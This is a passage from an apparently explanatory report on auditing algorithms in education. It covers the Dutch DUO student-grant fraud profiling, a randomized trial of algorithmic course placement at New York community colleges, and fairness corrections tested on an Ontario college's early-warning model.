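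Equalized odds would have been harder to test, because it requires knowing which students had misused the grant. DUO knew this only for students it had checked, and it had picked most of them using the score and the instructions. It also drew random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse by 3.6% and 3.8% of them. Those samples contained about 25 cases in total, too few to compare groups. By the usual formula, reliably distinguishing a 3% rate from a 6% rate would take about 750 students in each group.

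Algorithm Audit could still use these samples to test the criteria themselves. Some of the distance categories were consistently linked to misuse, but there was too little evidence of a link for age and type of education. Testing the score against random samples would therefore have shown that one of the two criteria behind the skew had little justification.

### Why more checks make a group look guiltier

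Suppose two groups of 10,000 students each have a 5% rate of misuse. If DUO checks 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, it finds 50 cases among 1,000 students in the first and 10 cases among 200 students in the second. The first group then accounts for 83% of known misuse, although both groups have the same misuse rate. Anyone who looks only at the cases will conclude that the first group cheats five times as much.

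The conclusion can also affect later checks. If the agency uses its 60 cases to set next year's weights, it will give more weight to whatever distinguishes the first group, inspect that group more and find even more cases there. Algorithm Audit warns that this could have happened in 2010, because nobody can now tell whether the 934 students used to set the weights were representative.

In the example, the agency could discover its mistake by comparing the share of inspections that find misuse in each group, which is 5% for both. At DUO, by contrast, Algorithm Audit's counts for 2014 imply that inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019 the gap was smaller, at roughly 51% and 32%.

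In 2014, students with a non-European background were about 22 times as likely as other students to have DUO record misuse against them. They were about 6 times as likely to be visited, and a visit to them was about 3.6 times as likely to end in a finding of misuse. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings mostly to over-inspection. That is consistent with the higher visit rate, but it doesn't explain why a larger share of those visits ended in a finding.

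Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a briefing for the education minister, acknowledges the jump between visits and findings and says its cause is uncertain. Besides over-inspection, it lists bias during the visits and a higher real rate of misuse as possible explanations. Selection could also have worked differently in each group. For instance, if staff picked students of Dutch origin more often for weak reasons, such as a long journey to college, fewer of those visits would have found misuse.

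The findings of misuse may themselves be unreliable. PwC reported that DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports, and journalists found that inspectors relied on vague conversations with neighbors. In Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*, a student with a Turkish background says inspectors told his aunt: "We often see fraud among people with your background." One complaint can't show how common this was. But the service under investigation made the findings of misuse itself, so a high rate of them is weak evidence about how students behaved.

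### Measuring a group without knowing who is in it

European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, so neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit could look up a student's background. The first audit, which the government published in March 2024, therefore could not measure bias by origin. Even without that data, it found that staff selected students who lived near their parents more often than the scores warranted.

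Algorithm Audit considered using public figures on the residents of each postcode but rejected them because students may differ from their neighbors. PwC used postcodes and found less skew than the later figures showed. In most years it also found no further skew at the home-visit stage, where the later figures show a large increase. Estimating students' backgrounds from their neighborhoods can therefore hide the stage that needs attention.

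Statistics Netherlands therefore did the matching. DUO sent it the students' records, including each student's risk category and the outcome of any visit. Statistics Netherlands linked them to its own data on countries of birth and returned counts for 1,401 groups of students, such as those aged 19 or 20 at research universities. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and published nothing on groups smaller than ten. Algorithm Audit could then calculate the shares at every stage without learning any student's background.

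The counts from this method include selections by risk category, but not by education, age and distance together, so Algorithm Audit could not check whether staff treated students the same when they differed only in origin. That check would have helped to separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the names.

Many organizations can't get even this much. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, tested a method that needs no group data. The method starts with all students in one cluster and splits it into two groups of similar students. It then repeatedly splits the cluster with the most variation in who is high risk, until any further split would make a cluster too small. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for bias, the researchers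 set aside a fifth of the data and used it to test the differences between clusters.

They applied it to the 214,599 students in 2014 who had a known risk category, and got three clusters.

| Main characteristics | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research universities, often far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly universities of applied sciences | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
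| More often vocational, closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from counts by Statistics Netherlands, which Holstege and colleagues used only afterwards to check the result. The counts were consistent with the result because the cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest share of students with a non-European background.

It was a fairly easy test, however, because the method grouped students by education, age and distance, the main inputs to the score. It was therefore likely to recover the pattern that DUO's rules had created. Anyone who had read the rules could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score high. The method also can't show that such a cluster matters. Someone has to know, or find out, that many of these students have a migration background. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the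 method as a starting point for human experts.

The choice of outcome also affects what an audit tests. This audit looked for differences in who got a high-risk score, so it tested the model. An auditor could use the same tool to look for differences in who received a visit, which would also test the staff's choices.

### Apology, repayment and a ruling on evidence

The checks became a public issue in June 2023, when Dutch journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers against DUO had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the score, and DUO was to check a random sample of students instead. In March 2024 he told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, and he apologized on behalf of the cabinet. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts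 a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

The data protection authority agreed in November 2024. According to DataGuidance, it found that DUO had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. Computable reports that the authority judged the data processing unlawful because the criteria had no objective justification, and said that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm. DUO did produce yearly reports on how much misuse the checks found, but Algorithm Audit found no internal study of whether the checks were biased.

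Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and classes the profiling as both racial discrimination and discrimination by socio-economic status. The second charge concerns all vocational students. A student at the lower vocational levels scored one and a half times as high as a research university student with the same age, distance and residence history. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government accepted that education type was not a justified criterion, but noted that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover it.

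The most far-reaching consequence was a ruling by the district court of Overijssel on 29 October 2024. The court found in one student's case that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, because discrimination in the selection had led to the visit. It excluded the evidence, which was the only basis for DUO's decision, as the minister reported in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024). The student won because of how DUO had chosen whom to visit, whereas an ordinary appeal depends on whether the student lived at the address.

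The government expected other decisions to fail for the same reason. In November 2024 it reversed every fine and grant clawback that had resulted from the risk-based checks since 2012. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reports that the government set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, an average of up to about €6,000 each. DUO began repaying students in September 2025.

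The money also goes to students who did misuse the grant, because the reversal applies whether or not DUO was right about them. This became contentious when the government planned to pay fined students a further €2,000 in damages. Member of parliament Boomsma objected to the plan in *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), but accepted that people wrongly labeled as fraudsters should be compensated.

### Random checks or a new profile

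Random checks give every student the same chance of a visit, which removes the skew introduced by the score and by staff choices. Over time, they also produce the unbiased figures on misuse that DUO lacked. The findings would still be biased if inspectors were biased during the visit itself.

Random checks are also much less efficient. DUO concluded that 38.9% of the students it selected in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019 had misused the grant, about ten times the rate in its random samples. At a rate of 3.6%, DUO would have needed around 34,000 random checks to reach the 1,240 cases it identified in 2014 by selecting roughly 3,200 students. If some of those findings were wrong, the real advantage of selection was smaller. It's also unclear how much of that advantage came from the score and how much from the staff.

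Algorithm Audit called the old process effective and did not recommend that DUO stop profiling. It advised DUO to justify any new profile with a larger random sample, avoid using the same criterion at two stages and consider hiding names from staff. Its results suggest that two categories, high and low risk, would be enough, since the six categories had no proven advantage.

A state commission on discrimination and racism took the opposite view in 2026. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that the commission advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and check people at random or check everyone. The commission argued that these methods are fairer, easier to explain and less likely to leave the government paying for mistakes later. The last argument has some force here, because the repayments equal more than seven years of the remaining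 misuse, which DUO estimated in 2017 at about €8 million a year. If the government still wants to profile people, the commission says, it should first show that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and test it for discriminatory effects.

DUO is nevertheless building a new system to detect misuse. In April 2026 a motion in the Tweede Kamer called for an external test of its proportionality, bias and discriminatory effects, and the education minister, Rianne Letschert, has promised an independent review before the system starts. Such a review can examine a score and the written instructions. But the skew from staff choices can be measured only after staff have selected students, so the stage-by-stage count would have to be repeated once the system is in use.

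## Course placement by algorithm: a randomized trial at seven New York colleges

The Dutch auditors could count the students selected at each stage of the checks, but they could not tell how the same students would have fared under another system. Researchers can find this out with a randomized trial. The early-warning trials mentioned earlier compared whole schools. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) reports a trial that compared individual students, 12,526 newcomers at seven community colleges in New York State.

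Community colleges are two-year public colleges that admit almost anyone who has finished high school, so the important decision is whether a student can start college-level mathematics and English or must take a remedial course first. The trial randomly assigned students to placement by a standard test or by an algorithm. Both groups had the same courses and teachers, so any later difference between them is the effect of the whole service, including its thresholds and the students' own choices about enrolling.

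### A test score or a formula

Most of the colleges had been using ACCUPLACER, a computer-based test from the College Board and the most common placement test in the United States. Each college set a cut score, and students below it took remedial courses, which cost tuition but carry no credit towards a degree. In 2011–12, 68% of first- and second-year students at American two-year colleges had taken a remedial course.

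The algorithm estimated a student's chance of getting a C or better in the first college-level course. Bergman and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each college and subject, using data on earlier students who had gone straight into that course. The main inputs were high-school grades, placement test scores, years since high school, and whether the student had a regular diploma or a GED (a certificate for people who didn't finish high school). The formulas did not use race, gender or income. Two of the colleges tried the algorithm only for English.

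The formulas were simple sums, because the colleges' software could handle little else and had to produce a placement as soon as a student finished the test. A typical one for mathematics was

chance of passing = 0.030 × grade average + 0.004 × algebra score + 0.020 × years since high school − 0.192 (if GED) − 2.303

The grade average is out of 100 and the algebra score runs from 20 to 120. A student straight from high school with an average of 80 and an algebra score of 60 has a predicted chance of 34%. Raising the average to 90 would increase that to 64%, while raising the algebra score to 100 would increase it to 50%.

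The colleges had no high-school average for 37% of the students in the trial. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023) warn in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, a follow-up of the same trial, that older students and immigrants may be unable to supply transcripts. The formula above seems not to have penalized students without an average. It adds as much for a missing average as for an average of 86, and the mean in the trial was 78.

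Even with grades included, the formulas left most of the variation in results unexplained. Test scores typically accounted for about 10% of the variation in who passed mathematics and less than 1% in English, and high-school grades added roughly another 10% in each subject. Including which high school a student came from added little, although some schools grade more strictly than others.

### Choosing who gets in

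The researchers gave each college a spreadsheet that projected what would happen at different thresholds. The first three columns below come from Bergman and colleagues' invented example for English, and the last follows from them.

| Lowest predicted chance admitted | Students admitted | Pass rate of those admitted | Passes per 100 students tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 40% | 60% | 24 |
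| 45% | 75% | 60% | 45 |
| 55% | 60% | 65% | 39 |
| 65% | 20% | 70% | 14 |

The pass rate counts only students admitted to the course, so it is highest at the strictest threshold, even though the fewest students pass there. According to Bergman and colleagues, the colleges chose thresholds that would keep pass rates at their past level, which generally meant admitting more students. Kopko and colleagues describe a second approach, in which staff kept the share of students admitted about the same.

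The minimum predicted chance of passing that colleges required for college-level courses ranged from 26% to 73% in mathematics and from 45% to 67% in English. A student with a 50% predicted chance of passing mathematics could take the college-level course at only three of the five colleges that used the algorithm for mathematics.

### What changed in the first term

The researchers assigned 6,393 students to the algorithm and 6,133 to the old test, and told neither the students nor their instructors which system had placed them. They also recorded what the other system would have decided. The algorithm changed the mathematics placement of 23% of its students and the English placement of 55%. Two thirds of the changes in mathematics and 90% of those in English moved the student up.

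| First term | Mathematics, old test | Change with algorithm | English, old test | Change with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level course | 37.6% | +6.6 points | 49.2% | +32.2 points |
| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 | 47.1% | +13.6 |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 | 29.2% | +7.0 |

Fewer than half of the extra placements led to an extra enrolment that term, partly because students could delay taking the course. Testing only the algorithm's decisions would therefore have greatly overstated students' gains in English.

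Students passed 63% of the college-level credits they attempted under the algorithm and 64% under the old test. Judging from the table, the pass rate in English fell slightly, from about 62% of those enrolled to 60%. That drop is small given that the algorithm raised first-term enrolment by more than a quarter, but it is less surprising because the old test scores were such weak predictors of who would pass English. If a test hardly separates students who will pass from those who won't, a college can admit many of the students it used to reject without much effect on the pass rate.

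Students placed by the algorithm also attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits on average, down from 3.5, and saved about $150 in tuition. The colleges paid about $140 more per student to set up and run the system, much of it for typing in data from high-school transcripts.

### Who gained places

| Placed in college-level course | Mathematics, old test | Change with algorithm | English, old test | Change with algorithm |
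|---|---|---|---|---|
| White students | 40.0% | +10.7 points | 54.0% | +29.7 points |
| Black students | 28.7% | +5.4 | 37.4% | +38.5 |
| Hispanic students | 41.8% | +3.6 | 50.5% | +30.9 |
| Men | 42.6% | +1.3 | 49.3% | +31.8 |
| Women | 33.6% | +14.0 | 49.1% | +33.5 |

Bergman and colleagues made 16 comparisons between groups and corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Three differences in placement remained significant after the correction. Women gained more than men in mathematics, Black students gained more than white students in English, and Hispanic students gained less than white students in mathematics. Remedial credits also fell more for students on Pell Grants, the federal aid for poorer students, than for other students.

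Adding the changes to the old rates gives rough estimates of the new gaps. In English, the gap between white and Black students fell from 17 points to 8. In mathematics, women went from 9 points behind men to about 4 points ahead, but the gap between white and Black students rose from 11 points to 17. That increase was not statistically significant after the correction, so it may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the algorithm narrowed every gap. Pass rates within each group stayed about the same.

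### Four and a half years later

The gain in English shrank from 6.6 percentage points in the first term to 2.1 by the ninth. Kopko and colleagues found that by then, 52.7% of students placed by the algorithm had passed college English with a C or better, compared with 50.6% of the others. In mathematics, the gain in pass rates was no longer statistically significant after the first term. The algorithm had no detectable overall effect on whether students earned a qualification or transferred to a four-year college. Some fading of the early gains was likely, because students who began in remedial courses had time to catch up.

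Kopko and colleagues conclude that gaps between groups neither widened nor narrowed, but their estimates are less conclusive. Among Black students, 46.0% had passed college English with the algorithm, compared with 41.7% without it. Among white students, the shares were 60.1% and 60.6%. The estimated gap therefore fell from 19 percentage points to 14, but the difference in effects between the groups was not statistically significant.

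The overall averages also combine students who gained with students who lost. Because the researchers knew both placements for every student, they could take the students on whom the two systems disagreed and compare the results of the two placements, which had been assigned randomly. By the ninth term, moving up had raised the chance of passing the college-level course by about 8 percentage points in mathematics and 7 in English, while moving down had lowered it by 5 points in mathematics and 7 in English.

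These effects roughly account for the overall results. According to the follow-up, the algorithm moved 16% of mathematics students up, which would add 1.3 points, and 10% down, which would subtract 0.5. In English, it moved 44% up and 7% down, so the losses offset much less of the gain.

The algorithm correctly identified the students it moved down as weaker. In the first term, students whom only the old test would have admitted passed 44% of their college-level mathematics credits, compared with 61% for students whom only the algorithm would have admitted. In English the figures were 50% and 63%. A test of the model would have counted this as a success. But a lower chance of passing doesn't mean that a remedial course will help, and the students the algorithm moved down did better when they went straight into the college-level course. The reports don't include an analysis of whether the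 harm fell evenly across groups, for which Kopko and colleagues judged the number of students too small.

*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024), a later synthesis, supports this account. It combines the New York results with those of a similar trial at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, for a total of 29,999 students. The second trial's rules could move students up but never down. Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from sending more students to college-level courses rather than from better predictions. Across the whole sample, they found no statistically significant effect on passing, credits or qualifications, mainly because the two placement systems agreed on 81% of students in mathematics and 68% in English.

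### Students whose results nobody had seen

Bergman and colleagues could fit their formulas only to students whom the old system had let into the college-level course. They couldn't know how the rejected students would have done if they had started there. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. Testing the formulas on other past students doesn't reveal the problem, since the old system selected them too.

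The trial filled much of the gap. The two systems rejected different students, and chance determined which system applied, so the algorithm admitted some students to the course whom the old test would have kept out. At most of the colleges, many students would still not have qualified under either system. At one college, however, 99% of the 905 students placed in English and 93% of the 1,679 placed in mathematics would have qualified under at least one.

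Bergman and colleagues used that college to compare two models. They fitted one only to students whom the old test would have admitted, as a developer working from past records would have to, and the other without that restriction. They then measured each model's mean squared error on students not used to fit either model. This error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of passing and the result, with a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0.

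| | Fitted to students the old test admits | Fitted without the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Error in English | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Error in mathematics | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Predicting a 50% chance for every student would produce an error of exactly 0.25, because each gap would be 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. The restricted English model did worse than this guess, which uses no data, and even the better models were only slightly more accurate than it.

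The restriction did so much damage in English because high-school grades and writing scores were weaker predictors among students whom the old test would have admitted than among those it would have rejected. A model trained only on the first group gave these inputs the wrong weights for the second. In mathematics the weights were mostly similar, and the two models' predictions correlated at 0.94, compared with 0.22 in English. Bergman and colleagues think that mathematics courses match the tests more consistently than English courses do, which may be why the mathematics model generalized better. The restricted models were also trained on fewer students, which could have added to the error.

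### Equal results, unequal placement

Since groups may differ in how many students are ready for the college-level course, Bergman and colleagues compared students who would have had the same result in it. Let *d*₁ be the gap in placement rates between two groups among students who would pass the college-level course, *d*₀ the gap among students who would not, and *μ* the share of all students who would pass. The unwarranted disparity is

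Δ = *μd*₁ + (1 − *μ*)*d*₀

Suppose 60% of students would pass. If the gap is 20 points among them and 10 points among the rest, Δ is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero, but Δ averages them, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel out.

The measure requires results for students whom a system rejects, so it is also subject to the selective labels problem. Bergman and colleagues calculated it only at the college where one system or the other would have admitted nearly everyone. For the few remaining students, they assumed first that all would pass and then that none would, which gives the ranges below.

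| Unwarranted disparity, in points | Old test | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: white over Black students | 14.6 to 18.8 | 6.0 to 6.8 |
| Mathematics: white over Hispanic students | 13.8 to 15.4 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Mathematics: men over women | 12.8 to 13.5 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| English: white over Black students | 21.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| English: white over Hispanic students | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| English: men over women | −2.7 | −0.5 to −0.4 |

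The old mathematics test placed white students in the college-level course at a rate 18 percentage points higher than Black students, and at least 80% of that gap remained among students with the same result. The algorithm more than halved the disparity but did not eliminate it.

The English disparity of 0.0, with a margin of error that also rounds to zero, suggests that the algorithm admitted almost every white and Hispanic student at this college. This makes the result less impressive than it looks, because a system that admits everyone has no disparity in placement, no matter how poor its predictions are.

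Like equalized odds, the measure treats recorded grades as accurate. Some students who qualified under one system started in a remedial course because they had been randomly assigned to the other. The trial could not show how those students would have done with direct placement, and Bergman and colleagues don't explain how they handled these missing outcomes.

### Fairer than what?

The mathematics algorithm fails a fairness test when judged on its own, because it placed Black students in the college-level course at least 6 points less often than white students with the same result. A college that rejected it for that reason would have kept the old test, which had a disparity of at least 15 points. For the students affected, the useful comparison is between the algorithm and the old test. A college still has good reason to reduce the algorithm's disparity, but that disparity doesn't justify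 going back to the old test.

The trial changed the predictor and the threshold together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each. A college could have kept its old test and lowered the cut score, which Litschwartz and colleagues recommend whether or not a college adopts new measures. A third group of students, placed that way, would have shown whether the algorithm added anything beyond admitting more people to college-level courses. The harm to students who moved down suggests that much of the benefit came from admitting more.

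The trial is still good evidence for testing the service as well as the model. Colleges couldn't learn from past records how rejected students would do, which was the main thing they needed to know before admitting more of them. They also couldn't learn from those records that an accurate prediction of failure would lead to a harmful placement. The English formulas looked like weak predictors fitted to an unrepresentative group, but the service built on them helped more students pass.

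Trials are hard to use as fairness tests because they need far more students to compare effects between groups than to measure an overall effect. By the usual formula, detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Even with 29,999 students, Litschwartz and colleagues could detect such differences in course completion only if they were at least 6 to 15 points, depending on the groups. They found none, but there could still be smaller differences that would matter to a college.

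The trial's quality is otherwise high. In What Works Clearinghouse's *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?* (2021), US government reviewers rated an earlier report on the trial as meeting their standards without reservations, because the trial was randomized and lost few students. But the researchers' entry in a public trial registry, *Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021), dates from June 2021, more than two years after the intervention ended, so readers can't use it to check which outcomes and groups the researchers had chosen before seeing any results.

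### Do remedial courses help anyone?

The algorithm predicted who would pass the college-level course, but a college might prefer to predict who would benefit from a remedial one. Bergman and colleagues tried this by estimating how the effect of remedial placement varied between students, measured in total credits earned. They used the students on whom the two systems disagreed, since chance had determined which course those students started in. By this estimate, only 10% of students would do better starting in remedial mathematics and 6% in remedial English. Placing students by expected benefit would change 63% of the algorithm's mathematics placements and 21% of its English ones, mostly by admitting more students to college-level courses.

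The students who seemed to benefit from remedial mathematics had better high-school grades than the rest, averaging 81 compared with 78, and much higher algebra scores. This pattern is strange enough to call for caution. Remedial courses may suit students who need only a little help, but the pattern could also be noise.

The estimate also extends to students who were not part of the comparison. If both systems sent a student to a remedial course, random assignment could not place that student directly in a college-level course. Across the two trials, this was true of 62% of students who took a mathematics placement test, and they had the weakest records. Litschwartz and colleagues say they can't tell whether such students would do better with direct placement. They report that among students who moved up, those with lower high-school grades gained at least as much as those with higher grades.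 But in their figures, the lower-grade group also did much better under the old test, which is odd and suggests that the labels may be swapped.

Many colleges have since replaced separate remedial courses with support that students take alongside the college-level course, so a low score adds a class instead of delaying the course. The trial doesn't cover that arrangement. It also left out students whose test results sent them to courses in English as a second language. Instructors noticed no change in their classes because the algorithm placed only half of the students in the trial, but they might notice one if a college used it for everyone. The research center behind both trials is planning new ones at colleges that offer support alongside the course.

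## Correcting a vendor's risk scores at an Ontario college

The New York researchers wrote their own placement formulas, and each college chose its own threshold. A college that buys an early-warning system usually has less control. The vendor chooses the model's data and training objective, and the contract generally bars the college from inspecting or retraining the model. The college is still responsible for how the scores affect its students. If the scores treat groups unequally, it can do little except adjust them after the model produces them.

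Researchers have developed many such corrections. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to adjust any trained model's output to meet equal opportunity. In *Fairness Theatre* (September 2026), Kelly McConvey, Angelina Zhai, Rebecca Li and Shion Guha tested six corrections on the records of a public college in Ontario.

### What the college could change

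Two of the researchers already knew the college well. For *This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024), McConvey interviewed 33 people at Centennial College in 2023 while working there full-time. The college had introduced its Early Alert System in 2022–23. One data scientist built the models on DataRobot, a commercial platform that cleans the data, tries many kinds of model and recommends one. The data scientist could see little of how the platform's algorithms worked. Advisers saw a red, yellow or green rating for each student, but not the probability behind it.

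Nobody was clearly responsible for dealing with bias. The data scientist relied on the platform's built-in check, and a director whose team used the scores trusted the data team to handle it. "If there's something wrong with the algorithm, we can't do anything without them," the director said.

However, the college's staff chose the outcome to predict and the data to include, so they could have dropped an input or predicted something else. *Fairness Theatre* assumes less control, such as a college has when it buys a finished product, so its results apply better to that kind of college than to Centennial.

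### A replica and six corrections

The researchers couldn't run the corrections on the live system, so they trained a replica of the same general type. They had the records of 168,550 students who started between 2008 and 2023, 42% of them international. They used half the records for training, a quarter for calibrating the scores and tuning the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 for testing. The replica uses 46 facts known when a student enters, including age and gender, to predict whether the student will finish the program in the allowed time. The researchers then treated the replica as sealed, as a vendor's model would be.

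*Fairness Theatre* had no figures from the live system to compare its replica with, and another replica of the same system gives some reason for caution. McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, used records from 2011 to 2019 and labeled the lowest 23% of scores high risk, as the college does. Among students who didn't finish, their replica flagged international students as high risk slightly more often than domestic ones, while the replica in *Fairness Theatre* flagged them less often. The different years and thresholds may explain the reversal, but it is unclear which of these two groups the live system flags more often. Both studies found that the model misses women who won't finish more often than it misses men who won't.

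The outcome is also a rough measure of who needs help, because a student who transfers to another college or runs out of money counts the same as one who fails. The researchers had no records of which past students received help, so the study can show who ends up on an adviser's list but not whether being on it helped them.

*Fairness Theatre* labels errors by predicted success, so its "false positives" are missed students and its "false negatives" are wrongly flagged ones. Before any correction, the replica flagged about 18% of students and missed 47% of those who didn't finish. (These totals and the head counts below are calculated from the published rates.)

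| Correction | What it does | Changed for age | Changed for gender | Changed for residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Searches for one new threshold for everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates the scores separately for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option | Resets uncertain predictions according to the student's group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Bias scores | Reverses predictions that look both uncertain and typical of one group | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
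| Bias mitigation | Redoes some predictions as if the student belonged to another group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group thresholds | Gives each group its own threshold so that flag rates match | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

The researchers adapted several of the corrections from published methods, so a failure may come from the adaptation. They also tried a seventh correction, but it handles only two groups, and comparing domestic with international students would have taken months of computing.

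### Closing a gap by emptying the list

For gender, the bias-score correction changed predictions for more students than any other method except the group thresholds. It gives each prediction a score that is high when the student's chance of success is close to 50% and more typical of one gender than another. It then reverses every prediction whose score is above a cutoff. The researchers tried several definitions of fairness and picked the most accurate version that kept the gap between groups within 5 percentage points. For gender, they used the version of equal opportunity that compares rates of wrongly flagged students.

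| | No correction | Bias scores | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 12% | 4% | 51% |
| Men flagged | 23% | 9% | 52% |
| Women wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 0.2% | 40.7% |
| Men wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 0.5% | 36.5% |
| Women missed | 56% | 84% | 12% |
| Men missed | 41% | 73% | 12% |

(Wrongly flagged is a share of the students who finished, and missed is a share of those who didn't.)

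The correction cut the gap in wrongly flagged students from 3.5 points to 0.3. It also narrowed the gap in missed students, from about 15 points to 10, and the gap in flag rates. But the list of flagged students also shrank, from about 7,400 to 2,600, and about 70% of the students who dropped off it did not finish their programs. A college that looked only at the gaps would see an improvement on every test.

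A system that flags nobody has no gaps between groups, like a placement system that admits everyone, but it misses every student in need. The bias-score correction moved the college towards flagging nobody. When the researchers enforced the 5-point limit for residency, the correction instead flagged every student, so they had to relax the limit to 10 points.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of result "levelling down", a term from moral philosophy for reaching equality by making people worse off. The correction did benefit some students, since about 1,450 fewer were wrongly flagged and exposed to any stigma the flag carries. If a flag led to a home visit from a fraud inspector, as at DUO, that benefit could justify the change. But this college flags students to help them, so missing a student who needs help is a more serious error than wrongly flagging one,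 and the correction targeted wrongful flags.

### Forty-two students

The correction for gender changed predictions even though the gap between men and women was already within the 5-point limit. The correction for age, where the gaps were also within the limit, changed none. A third group, whose gender is recorded as unknown, probably triggered the gender changes. This group combines non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing records. It has 154 members in the whole dataset, or 0.09%, and 42 in the test data.

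Eighteen of the 42 finished their programs, and the replica had wrongly flagged six of them, a rate of 33%, about 30 percentage points above the rate for women. The correction could meet its limit only by bringing this rate close to the others, which it did by removing flags in all three groups. *Fairness Theatre* doesn't draw this connection, but the figures are hard to explain otherwise. If this explanation is right, a disparity affecting a few students led the correction to take more than 4,800 students off the list.

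The 33% is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 57%. By the usual formula, measuring such a rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 340 students who finished, more than twice the number of unknown-gender students in 15 years of records. Another of the corrections, the decoupled classifiers, makes no estimate for groups of fewer than 20 and flags everyone in them.

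*Fairness Theatre* concludes that none of the corrections served this group well. That is a reasonable conclusion about wrongly flagged students, but the replica missed only 7 of the 24 students in the group who didn't finish (29%), a lower rate than for women or men. If a flag brings useful help, these students may have been better served than most. Because the group is so small, a college would learn more by talking to these students than by including them in an automatic limit. Talking to them would also let the college distinguish non-binary students from missing records, which the test can't do.

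### More flags than advisers can handle

The group thresholds gave the best result on missed students, missing 12% of both women and men. To achieve this, the correction set each group's threshold so that about half the group fell below it. In the researchers' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, compared with about 35 without the correction.

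If the advisers could still see only 35 students each and picked them at random from the longer list, they would reach about 30% of both the women and the men who won't finish. With the original list, they would have reached 44% of these women and 59% of these men. The correction makes the service equal but worse for both groups, even though the model misses a much smaller share of the students who won't finish.

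Advisers could avoid this by starting with the students at highest risk, but that would largely recreate the original list. Centennial's advisers couldn't do this anyway, because they saw only colors. According to McConvey and colleagues, the yellow band covered students with about a 40% to 80% chance of finishing, and the model's probabilities were least reliable in that band. An adviser could easily read yellow as moderate need when it partly meant that the prediction was uncertain.

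If the help were cheap, such as a text message about tutoring, a college might be willing to send it to half its students and miss only 12% of those in need. The same correction can therefore make the service much better or worse, depending on how many students it can help.

*Fairness Theatre* treats a flag rate of 8% to 25% as realistic for advisers. That range comes from what the replica flagged before correction. The researchers judged it plausible from the earlier fieldwork but didn't measure how many students advisers could see. They also chose the 50% target themselves. The method would also work with a target of 18%, which would have kept the list at its original length, but they don't report testing that. Their result rules out flagging half the college but is weak evidence about equal flag rates in general.

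### Treating the smaller group as disadvantaged

The bias-mitigation correction comes from *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018). In that version, someone first specifies which group is disadvantaged. The method then identifies members of that group whose prediction would change if only their group changed. The students most affected get the prediction they would have had in the other group.

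This requires sending altered student records through the model, which the researchers assumed a vendor would not allow, so they trained a simple substitute model to estimate its outputs. They also had the software automatically treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. For residency, that was international students.

All 706 changes took international students off the list, and about 570 of those students did not finish. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. Nothing changed for domestic students. The researchers repeated the process 20 times with different random starting points and got the same result each time.

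*Fairness Theatre* calls the correction misdirected because the replica already predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. That is true if a prediction of success is a benefit. Lohia and colleagues designed their method for cases such as loans and arrests, where the desired outcome is obvious. In an early-warning system, students who need help are better off if the model predicts that they will fail. By that standard, the software correctly identified international students as disadvantaged, but its correction made the disadvantage worse. Before the correction, the replica missed 56% of international students who didn't finish, compared with 44% of domestic students.

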